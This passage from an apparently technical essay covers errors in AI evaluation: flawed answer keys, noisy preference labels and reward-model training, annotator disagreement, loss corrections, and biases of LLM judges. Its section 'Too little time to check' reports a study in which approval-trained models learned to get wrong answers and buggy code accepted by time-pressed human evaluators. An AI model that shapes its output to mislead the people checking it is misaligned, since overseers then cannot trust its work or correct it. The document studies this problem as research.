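A model that always gives the right answer has $a = 1$ and $m = 0$, so it scores $1 - f$. If the 15.4% of HLE keys that are disputed are all wrong, it would score 84.6%. It would score 74% if every repair by Zhai and colleagues had changed the accepted answer, but some repairs only fixed a question's wording or formatting.

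When a model scores near the maximum possible with a flawed answer key, most of the answers marked wrong reflect errors in the key. If 15.4% of the keys are wrong ($f = 0.154$), a model that answers 95% of the sound questions correctly and matches no wrong keys scores 80.4%. Of the 19.6 points it misses, 15.4 come from wrong keys and only 4.2 from its own errors. Someone who studies these failures to learn what AI still can't do will mostly be studying errors in the key.

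A model that scores higher than the percentage of keys that are correct must be matching some wrong keys. It may make the same common mistake as the key's author, guess the expected answer on a multiple-choice question, or have seen the key in training, as models had with some SWE-bench tasks. Matching wrong keys can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. For example, if 150 of 1,000 keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 85%. A model that matches 820 of the 850 correct keys and has memorised 60 of the wrong ones scores 88%.

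Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes Epoch's newer benchmark, which has no answer key. It consists of 68 mathematical problems that were unsolved in August 2026, and a model must prove or disprove each one in Lean. The benchmark therefore can't contain wrong reference answers, but Burnham warns that the formal problem statements may still contain errors.

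## Preference labels used to train models

Developers train models on preference labels, so an error in a label can change the model itself, while an error in an answer key only gives the model the wrong score. An annotator typically sees a prompt with two or more outputs and picks the best one. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, annotators ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, so a ranking of nine supplied 36 pairwise comparisons.

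### From choices to a reward model

A reward model reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a number, $r(x,y)$. To fit it, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, the same one that SciArena used to rank systems. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, give the standard form. If $y_w$ is the answer that the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one that lost, then

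$$d = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l), \qquad P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

and training lowers the average of the loss

$$\ell(d) = -\log \sigma(d)$$

If $d = 1$, the reward model assigns a 73% probability to the annotator's choice, and the loss is 0.31. At $d = 3$, the probability is 95% and the loss is 0.05. If the reward model scores the rejected answer one point higher ($d = -1$), the loss is 1.31, and training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's.

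Only the difference between two answers' scores matters, so adding five points to every score changes nothing. The model also assumes that each answer has one hidden score that is the same for every judge.

Some data sets record how strongly the annotator preferred the winner. Llama 2's developers subtracted a margin from $d$ that ranged from 3 for "significantly better" to 0 for "negligibly better", so that a clear winner had to outscore the loser by more. Others turn the grades into probabilities such as 0.95 and 0.65. Afsharrad and colleagues object that people pick these numbers by hand, without an account of how annotators decide between "better" and "slightly better". Their method learns the cut-offs between grades from the data, and its predictions were within one grade of the annotator's about 85% of the time.

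### How often annotators agreed

Ouyang and colleagues (2022), who trained InstructGPT, reported that their annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that a second group, who had supplied no training data, did so 77.3% of the time. Bai and colleagues (2022), who collected comparisons of replies for helpfulness and harmlessness, found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

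The calculation used for the olympiad graders converts these agreement rates into rough error rates. If every pair has a right answer and annotators make mistakes independently at the same rate, 72.6% agreement implies that about 16% of labels are wrong, and 63% implies about 25%. The assumption that every pair has a right answer is doubtful for many chat replies, since two people can want different things from an answer.

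### Estimated noise in public data sets

Most public data sets have one label per comparison, so nobody can measure how often labelers agree. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the noise in five of them with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels a classifier confidently contradicts. Their estimate is the fraction of labels it flags.

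| Data set | Who supplied the labels | Labels | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

I doubt that the last two figures are error rates, because labels that were wrong 48% of the time would be barely better than coin tosses. More likely, the figures are high because both data sets record comparisons, while Pan and colleagues use models that score one answer at a time. The 321,600 labels in HH-RLHF are exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in its training set, which suggests that each answer became a separate example, labelled as chosen or rejected. When a good answer is rejected in favour of a better one, a classifier that scores it alone will predict that it was chosen, and Cleanlab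 will then flag the correct label as an error.

The low figures are not reassuring either, because Cleanlab flags labels that differ from a classifier's predictions and can miss consistent mistakes. If the model that labelled UltraFeedback always favoured long answers, a classifier could learn to predict that, and Cleanlab would flag few of the resulting labels.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that public labels can be quite unreliable. The team gathered 40 million public preference pairs, most with model-written text, and used people and models to filter them down to 26 million. When they also trained on pairs from the discarded 14 million with the winner and loser swapped, their best reward model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Swapping correct labels should have lowered the score, so many of the original labels were probably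 backwards. The discarded pairs make up 35% of the collection, but models did most of the filtering, so this isn't a measured error rate either.

### People, models and both together

Liu and colleagues also compared four labelling methods by using each to relabel pairs that people had already verified. The table shows how often each method reproduced the verified label.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
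|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models and people | 87% | 77% |
| Models and people, with similar labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

The annotators who made the verified labels could use search engines and leading language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. The test therefore favours methods that combine people and models. The examples in the last row came from the same verified collection, which may also have helped that method. Annotators also discarded pairs they couldn't decide, so all four methods would probably do worse on ordinary data.

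Liu and colleagues conclude from their experience of labelling that models are more efficient and reliable than human annotators on mathematics and code. They give no separate figures for those subjects, and models alone did 6 points worse than people alone on objective pairs as a whole. Their conclusion could still be right, because the objective pairs also include many requests for information, where a model without a search engine may not know the facts.

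The claim is also about a particular kind of annotator. Liu and colleagues used a team of fewer than 20 people, who spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair and, they acknowledge, were not experts in every kind of problem. A model can do better than such an annotator on a hard integral and still be worse than a mathematician. Models have improved greatly at both subjects since 2025, so the claim is more likely to be true now than when Liu and colleagues made it.

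In a controlled test, human filtering of the training data improved the resulting reward model much more than filtering by models alone (2.3 points versus 0.1). Giving the models similar human-labelled examples closed 0.9 points of that gap.

### Too little time to check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people misjudge answers when they are short of time. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether a model had chosen the right one of two answers to a question about a long passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need around 15 minutes to read. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write tests. The correct verdicts came from people without a time limit for the first task and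 from full sets of tests for the second.

The researchers did this with model outputs from before and after training for approval. For the reading task, they trained against two reward models, one fitted to judgements of similar answers and one to votes from Chatbot Arena. For code, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, which imitates how their students checked code.

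| Task and source of reward | Error rate before | Error rate after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Code, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Random guessing would give a 50% error rate, so the readers were only slightly better than chance at the start and in one case worse than chance afterwards. The false positive rates are from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions it failed. Wen and colleagues did not give anyone a longer time limit, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the mistakes the time limit caused.

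The models had about 7 billion parameters and are far weaker than current ones, and the rates for code come from only ten students. But the finding that a group of annotators doesn't have a fixed error rate still applies. The same kind of people, with the same time and pay, made more mistakes once the outputs had changed, so a noise rate measured on last year's model may be too low for this year's.

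### Confident wording

Annotators also have to decide which claims to check, and an answer's tone affects that decision. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models summarise news, describe products and explain how to do things. The models were given a hidden instruction to sound cautious and unsure, or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample. The table excludes answers that crowdworkers marked as refusals.

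| Tone | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the tones in the opposite order from the researchers, finding the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages imply that they checked only about 50 to 60 answers for each tone. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could therefore be chance, but the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large for that. Hosking and colleagues think the cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

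The researchers told the crowdworkers to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, and paid them £0.60 to check two answers for seven kinds of error. Median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair probably took less than three minutes. The researchers then used the most common verdict among several crowdworkers, so an error that only one person caught would not appear in the results.

More assertive answers also got higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This is weaker evidence of bias, because an assertive tone may be more justified in a good answer.

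Later tests found a similar bias in reward models, though toward style in general rather than a confident tone. Liu and colleagues tested earlier reward models on pairs of answers in which only one was right. The best open model among these, with 70 billion parameters, scored the right answer higher 80% of the time when the styles were similar, but only 54% of the time when the wrong answer had the better style. Their own 8-billion-parameter model, trained on the filtered labels, did so 95% and 86.5% of the time, so better labels can remove much of this bias even in a small model.

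### Missed bugs

Checking code for bugs is slow, and annotators approve a lot of buggy code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to critique code and found that it caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the same kind of code. For bugs that occurred naturally in AI-written code, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated as flawless, mostly in non-code tasks.

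The critic also invented bugs, which could lead a reviewer to reject good code. Contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. Filtering out these false alarms matters because similar lists of suspected problems may have made the model judges in the Ramanujan Challenge too strict on written proofs.

### Unclear instructions

Annotators who are asked only which answer is better must decide for themselves what "better" means. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators filter three similar sets of answer pairs with different amounts of guidance, then trained a reward model on each filtered set. The starting model scored 71.0. The score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 when they also had a description of what a good answer to that prompt should contain, and by 3.2 with the full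 procedure, which added search engines, language models and rules for using them.

Clearer criteria therefore added 0.7 points. Reward models trained on the three unfiltered sets already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the benefit of the criteria alone is uncertain. The tools and rules added another 2.1 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. Telling people what to look for may not help much if they have no way to check for it.

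Even with careful definitions, people's general impression of an answer can affect how they rate specific qualities. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in these answers, even though the instructions told them to judge factual accuracy regardless of the prompt. Their dislike of the irrelevant answers had affected their judgment of accuracy.

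### Differences of taste

Some disagreement would remain even if labelers had unlimited time and perfect instructions. SciArena's researchers agreed with their own earlier verdicts more often than with a colleague's, and physicians often disagreed about HealthBench replies. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, people without model tools did slightly worse on subjective pairs than on objective ones.

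Nobody has made a mistake in such a case, but the reward model gives each answer only one score. If 60% of users prefer a short answer and 40% a detailed one, its best fit scores the short one $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ higher. A system trained to maximise that score will learn to give everyone the short answer. Liu and colleagues also noticed that when they mixed pairs with opposite preferences, their reward models tended to pick up irrelevant patterns such as text format, though they give no figures for this.

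### One judge, two panels

Narayanan's comparison of experts and crowdworkers shows how much the choice of panel can matter. It used 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The judge was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which anyone can download. The table shows correlations averaged over the four qualities.

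| | Experts | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and the panel's average | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| One member and the rest of the panel | 0.76 | 0.62 |

The crowdworkers agreed with each other quite well, so they weren't clicking at random. A weak judge doesn't explain the poor match with their ratings either. The experts' average predicted those ratings as badly as the judge did. When Narayanan tried six sizes of the judge model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the correlation with experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

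Researchers often correct a correlation for noise in the ratings by dividing it by the highest correlation that the noise allows. For coherence, that maximum is 0.89 for the experts and 0.91 for the crowdworkers. The correction raises the judge's correlation with experts from 0.57 to 0.64 and leaves its correlation with crowdworkers at 0.03. It accounts only for random error, so it can't detect whether a panel consistently measures something other than coherence.

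Sixteen systems generated the summaries. The choice of system accounted for 27% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, which is what chance would produce. A developer would therefore have learned almost nothing from the crowdworkers' ratings about which system to choose. The article being summarised accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, so most of their agreement is still unexplained.

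The two panels worked under different conditions, which may have mattered as much as who was on them. The experts rated everything twice and saw each other's first scores before the second round, which brought their ratings closer together. The crowdworkers rated once, without seeing anyone else's scores. Narayanan tested only one data set, because few others include separate ratings of the same texts by two groups. The results don't show that the experts were right, but they do mean that a claim of agreement with human labels is incomplete without a description of who the labelers were and how they worked.

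### Random flips and consistent bias

Suppose annotators would choose answer A over answer B 90% of the time, but a faulty form reverses a random 20% of their choices. A then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the recorded comparisons. The gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers shrinks from $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2$ to $\log(0.74/0.26) = 1.0$, but A still scores higher. With enough data, random flips at any rate below 50% preserve the order. For closely matched answers, developers need about 2.8 times as many labels to get the same precision at a 20% flip rate as they would without flips.

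Even a few flipped labels can have a large effect on clear-cut pairs. A label pulls on the gap with strength $1 - \sigma(d)$, the probability that the reward model gave to the other outcome. At a gap of 3, the strength is 0.05 for a correct label and 0.95 for a flipped one, about 20 times as much. If one label in 21 is flipped, the two pulls balance at that gap, and it stops growing no matter how much better the winner is.

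A consistent bias among annotators can reverse the ranking that a reward model learns. Suppose answer A is correct but cautious, and answer B is wrong but confident. If half of the annotators are careful and choose A 90% of the time, while the other half always choose the confident answer, A wins only 45% of the comparisons and the reward model scores B higher. Collecting more labels from the same annotators only reinforces the wrong ranking.

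Liu and colleagues' results suggest that public preference data sets have problems beyond randomly flipped labels. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on their starting reward model, but adding filtered pairs did. If random flips were the only problem, the unfiltered pairs should have helped somewhat, unless they covered nothing new.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If a known share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped at random, developers can replace the ordinary loss with

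$$\tilde{\ell}(d) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(d) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-d)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Here $d$ is the gap in favour of the answer labelled the winner, and $\ell(d)$ is the ordinary loss for that label. With the label reversed, the loss would be $\ell(-d)$. The formula subtracts a share of this reversed loss to cancel what flipped labels add on average, and the denominator restores the original scale.

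To see why this works, take a pair whose correct label would give a loss of $a$ and whose flipped label would give $b$. As Pan and colleagues show for noisy labels in general, the average ordinary loss is a mixture, here $(1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon b$. The reversed loss averages $(1-\varepsilon)b + \varepsilon a$. Combining the two as in the formula gives

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon b\big] - \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)b + \varepsilon a\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,a}{1-2\varepsilon} = a$$

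The terms in $b$ cancel, and the average equals the ordinary loss with correct labels. For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a gap of 2 in favour of the better answer, the corrected loss is −0.54 for a correct label and 2.79 for a flipped one. The average is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.13, the same as the ordinary loss with a correct label. Without the correction, the average would be 0.53.

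For the Bradley–Terry loss, $\ell(-d)$ equals $\ell(d) + d$, so the formula simplifies to

$$\tilde{\ell}(d) = \ell(d) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,d$$

The correction lowers the loss as the gap between the two responses' scores widens, which offsets the shrinking that flipped labels cause. It also leaves the loss with no lower limit. A large reward model that memorises its training pairs, including the flipped ones, can keep lowering the loss by widening every gap, so developers have to stop training early or penalise extreme scores.

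When labels are very noisy, the correction is highly sensitive to errors in the estimated flip rate. Dividing by $1 - 2\varepsilon$ multiplies the loss by 1.7 at a flip rate of 20%, by 5 at 40%, and by more than 22 at the 47.8% that Pan and colleagues estimated for SHP.

The loss correction also does not repair a consistent bias in the labels. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong overall, but 55% are wrong when a confident wrong answer is paired with a cautious correct one. If developers set the assumed flip rate, $\varepsilon$, to 0.2 for all pairs, the corrected loss on those difficult pairs gives an average weight of 0.42 to preferring the correct answer and 0.58 to preferring the wrong one, so training still favours the wrong answer. Developers would need a separate flip rate for those pairs, and they would need correct labels for a sample of them to estimate it.

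Pan and colleagues tested several remedies by flipping labels in three data sets and measuring how well reward models predicted the untouched test labels. On HelpSteer, a reward model with ordinary training explained 8.7% of the variation in the test labels. F-correction, a related method that adjusts the model's predictions for estimated flip rates, raised this to 11.6%, and their own method, SelectiveRM, raised it to 30.8%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the figures were 64.2%, 66.8% and 77.2%, in the same order.

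SelectiveRM compares each label with the model's predictions for answers of similar meaning and discards the labels that fit worst. The share it discards is set to Cleanlab's estimate of the noise rate. This works well for scattered flipped labels, which differ from the labels on similar answers. But if annotators usually approve confident wrong answers, those labels are consistent with one another, and the method may discard the few labels from people who noticed the error.

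## What the cases share: causes of error

The table collects agreement figures from the fields covered so far and adds two more. For *QuArch* (2025), eleven specialists in computer architecture graded 925 answers to questions in their field. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two researchers compared answers about statutes with the official answers.

| Material | Who supplied the labels | Agreement between people | Judge's agreement with people | Measure |
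|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answers | Mostly graduate students | 81% | 85% (GPT-4) | Raw agreement without ties |
| Olympiad proofs, right or wrong | Former contestants | 90.4% | 90.8% (GPT-5) | Raw agreement |
| Olympiad proofs, marks out of 7 | Two experts | 0.76 | Below 0.70 (20 models) | Quadratic weighted kappa |
| Medical replies | Physicians | 0.681 | 0.707 (GPT-4.1) | Macro F1 |
| Answers from scientific literature | Researchers | 82% | 65.1% (o3) | Raw agreement |
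| Criticisms of scientific papers | Scientists | 85.8% | 87.9% (Claude Opus 4.7) | Raw agreement |
| Coding agents' work, by criterion | Two groups of annotators | 90.5% | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) | Balanced accuracy |
| Computer architecture | Specialists | 90.9% | 89.4% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Raw agreement |
| Statute law | Two researchers | 0.88 | 88.3% | Kappa for people, raw agreement for the judge |

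The chat, medical and right-or-wrong proof rows come closest to a fair comparison between a model judge and a person. In several other rows, the two figures measure different things. The researchers' 82% on scientific literature seems to include ties, but o3's 65.1% excludes them. The annotators' 90.5% on coding work follows almost directly from the method used to settle disagreements.

The computer architecture row is also misleading, though less obviously, because it makes the judge look on par with an expert. *QuArch* compares two experts with each other but compares the judge with the experts' final consensus. The two experts disagreed on 9.1% of answers, and a third expert then sided with one of them. On average, each of the two therefore matched the consensus on 95.5% of answers, about six points more than the judge did.

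Converting the statute law figures to kappa makes them comparable. The published counts give 0.74 for the judge, well below the 0.88 between the two people. The judge was too strict, rejecting 15% of the good answers and accepting only 3% of the bad ones.

Agreement percentages from different rows can't be ranked, because chance agreement varies. The scientists agreed about criticisms more often than the chat voters agreed about answers, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.28, compared with about 0.62 for the voters if the two answers won equally often. Kappa was about 0.80 for the olympiad graders and 0.36 for the physicians.

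### Questions the judge can't answer

A judge without a reference solution has to work out the correct answer itself. To test how much this limits judges, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with full solutions for *No Free Labels*, spending about an hour on each. One question is about how a telephone lease affects a firm's accounts. The lease costs \$21,000 over two years, or \$10,500 a year, so the nine months to the end of December cost \$7,875.

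The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. GPT-4 had written the reference answers for these, and the researchers rewrote the 15 that were wrong or badly reasoned. Six models, including GPT-4o, answered all 200 questions. Three people marked each answer, and the researchers dropped the 14% of answers without a clear consensus.

Five of the models then acted as judges, with either no reference, their own answer to the question, or a human-written solution as the reference. The table shows GPT-4o's kappa with the experts. Exactly one answer in each pair was correct.

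| Task, and GPT-4o's own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, own answer correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Pairs, own answer wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Single answers, own answer correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Single answers, own answer wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

GPT-4o's main difficulty in grading answers to questions it had failed was not knowing the correct answer, rather than the questions being harder to grade, because a correct reference raised its agreement on them to 0.81 or more. With a human-written reference, even the small Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.63 on the pairs from questions it had failed, twice GPT-4o's figure without a reference. GPT-4o did worse on pairs when its own wrong answer was the reference, probably because it then favoured answers with the same mistake.

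Krumdick and colleagues also tested wrong references, for which people edited the solutions to change the final answer but keep the style. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' kappa was 0.69 with a correct human solution, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a wrong one. It was 0.61 when the reference was a GPT-4o answer that people had checked, so an expert may only need to verify a model's solution, which is usually quicker than writing one.

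A judge that always followed wrong references would reject nearly every answer and have a kappa near 0. The judges did slightly better because they sometimes accepted correct answers that didn't match the reference. Most of these verdicts came from careless comparison, but in some cases the judge identified the reference as wrong and overrode it.

Overruling a reference answer helps when that answer is wrong, but it also means that the reference doesn't fully determine the score. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with other names or terms of the same type, and asked judges to mark answers only against the reference supplied. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The most common error was rejecting answers that matched the new reference.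 The drop almost disappeared when the new reference agreed with what a judge already believed. A judge like GPT-4o may therefore keep marking by an outdated fact after someone has corrected the answer key.

Reference solutions made little difference to GPT-5's judgments in the Open Proof Corpus, possibly because it could already solve most of those problems. References should help most on problems near the limit of a judge's ability, but experts also have the most trouble writing correct references for those problems.

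### Do judges favour their own answers?

Many studies have found that models choose their own outputs more often than other judges or people do. But a strong model's answers are often better, so choosing them may be correct. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated correct choices from mistaken ones by using maths, factual and programming questions with checkable answers. Eleven judges each compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents.

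When strong judges preferred their own answers, they were usually right. In maths pairs with exactly one correct answer, the largest Qwen2.5 model was right 97% of the times it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers but were more likely to prefer those answers to correct ones.

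Even the 86% doesn't prove that the model favours its own work. A model that misunderstands a problem may find the resulting wrong answer convincing no matter who wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and keeping the opponent's answer fixed. If $s$ is the probability that the judge votes for an answer over the opponent's, the preference due to authorship is

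$$\Delta = s(\text{own wrong answer}) - s(\text{another model's wrong answer})$$

On maths problems, Llama 3.1 70B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 28.3% and other models' wrong answers 30.4%, so it showed no self-preference. The largest Qwen2.5 model gave its own wrong answers 54.1% and other models' 34.1%, but this result comes from only 20 questions. Over 37,448 comparisons from reproductions of four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline from other models' wrong answers.

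Some strong judges showed larger effects than the low average. For the largest Qwen2.5 model on maths and factual questions, and for Llama 3.3 70B on factual questions, about a third of the measured preference remained after the baseline was subtracted. The subtraction could also remove some of the real bias, because a judge may also favour a replacement answer from a closely related model.

Another way to hold quality constant is to compare different judges on the same answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) did this with four families of open models in *Who Judges Matters* and found that judges favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did. A common measure of family preference correlated at 0.95 with the models' ability, so it mostly reflected which family wrote better answers. Much of the remaining preference was associated with how probable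 the judge found the text, which suggests that judges favour wording similar to their own.

Checkable criteria don't remove the problem. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had judges predict whether programs would pass particular tests. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly predict a pass for its own failing code as for failing code from unrelated models. The ratio is so high partly because GPT-5 rarely made this mistake with other models' code. The researchers then grouped the problems by how often the judges overall misjudged them, and the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. This grouping can't show whether GPT-5 favours its own code, because a misunderstanding that led it to write a bug may also stop it from seeing the bug.

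On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's scores with those from a panel of five models and subtracted the judge's general leniency. By this measure, GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points too high out of 100 and the smallest Gemma model scored its own 10.9 points too high, while the Llama judges showed no clear self-preference. The panel can also be wrong, so GPT-5's answers may have deserved some of the extra points.

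Hiding the models' names is an easy precaution against self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference when judges didn't know which model had produced an output. Judges scored an output higher when it was labeled as their own and lower when it was labeled as another model's, even when the labels were false. Longer reasoning is a less certain remedy. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results after subtracting their baseline.

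Self-preference exists, but the raw figures greatly exaggerate it because they include ordinary mistakes. With those mistakes excluded, the effect is often a few points, which is enough to decide a close comparison.

### Shared mistakes

Choosing a judge from another company doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did accurate models from different companies.

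Faulty answer keys may account for part of this overlap. Both data sets in the study used questions from MMLU, where the audit described earlier found wrong keys on at least 1.2% of the questions it covered. If a model that scores 90% answers the wrongly keyed questions correctly, at least 12% of its apparent mistakes are correct answers, and other strong models will share them. This can't explain an overlap as high as 60%, but it could exaggerate how much the overlap increases with accuracy.

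Shared mistakes tend to make the gap between weaker and stronger systems look smaller than it is. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, accepts answers that match its own and rejects the rest. A weaker system gets 60 right, including 55 that the judge also gets right. Both are wrong on 15 questions. If they make the same mistake on 60% of these, the judge accepts 9 wrong answers, and the system's score is 55 + 9 = 64. A stronger system gets 90 right, including 78 that the judge also gets right. Both are wrong on 8, and at the same 60% rate the judge accepts about 5 of those wrong answers, for a score of 83. This reduces the measured gap to 19 points, from a true gap of 30.

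When Kim and colleagues used models' own answers to mark other models, each judge overrated most systems weaker than itself and underrated stronger ones. A judge that reads an explanation could do better than one that only compares final answers, but the experiments with references suggest that it often won't do better on questions it can't answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges that read written answers and had no reference. They measured how similar two models are with a statistic built like Cohen's kappa:

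$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average probability that the two models choose the same option, $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option, and $n$ is the number of options. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 65% of the questions by chance. If they agree on 85%, their similarity is (0.85 − 0.65) / 0.35 = 0.57.

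Nine judges marked answers from 39 models, and all nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the small Qwen model got only 41% right on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama got 51%.

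### How many votes a panel is worth

If judges share mistakes, adding more of them to a panel helps less than it seems. When $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.39 = 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all fail on fewer than one.

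Polling one judge repeatedly has the same limit. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) tested how well models predicted which version of a web page or product would win a real trial with users. Sixteen votes from one judge were equivalent to only 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes. Measured by kappa, judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as with the real outcomes, so even a unanimous panel could be wrong about which version would win.

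A weak member can also lower a panel's accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested panels that took the median of several judges' scores on seven sets of graded answers, and found none clearly better than the best single judge on any set. Panels can still reduce self-preference. On checkable instructions, Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced it but did not eliminate it, and that including accurate judges mattered more than including different families.

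Some combinations of judges do better than these results suggest. The three strongest judges of AI-written research reports shared only 16% of their mistakes. Anyone building a panel can measure that overlap on a few hundred labelled items to see whether a second judge is worth paying for.

### What the rubric leaves out

A judge with general knowledge of a subject may still be unable to tell which details matter to the people who work in it. In *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues studied one-line reports that a model writes from an oil rig's sensor data. In one example, the human reference describes lowering a 12¼-inch drilling assembly from 6,213 to 6,401 feet and washing down the last section, with the pump rates and pressures. The model's report describes drilling in a 12½-inch hole at depths from 6,250 to 6,350 feet. The two reports share much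 of their vocabulary, but an engineer would see that the model's report has the wrong operation, size and depths.

The researchers tried three ways of getting a score from 0 to 10 from a judge. The simplest prompt gave only brief instructions. The second gave eight weighted criteria based on experts' knowledge and let the judge combine them. In the third, the judge scored each criterion and a program combined the scores. Half the weight was on whether the main operation matched, and 6.25% on remaining details such as losses of drilling fluid.

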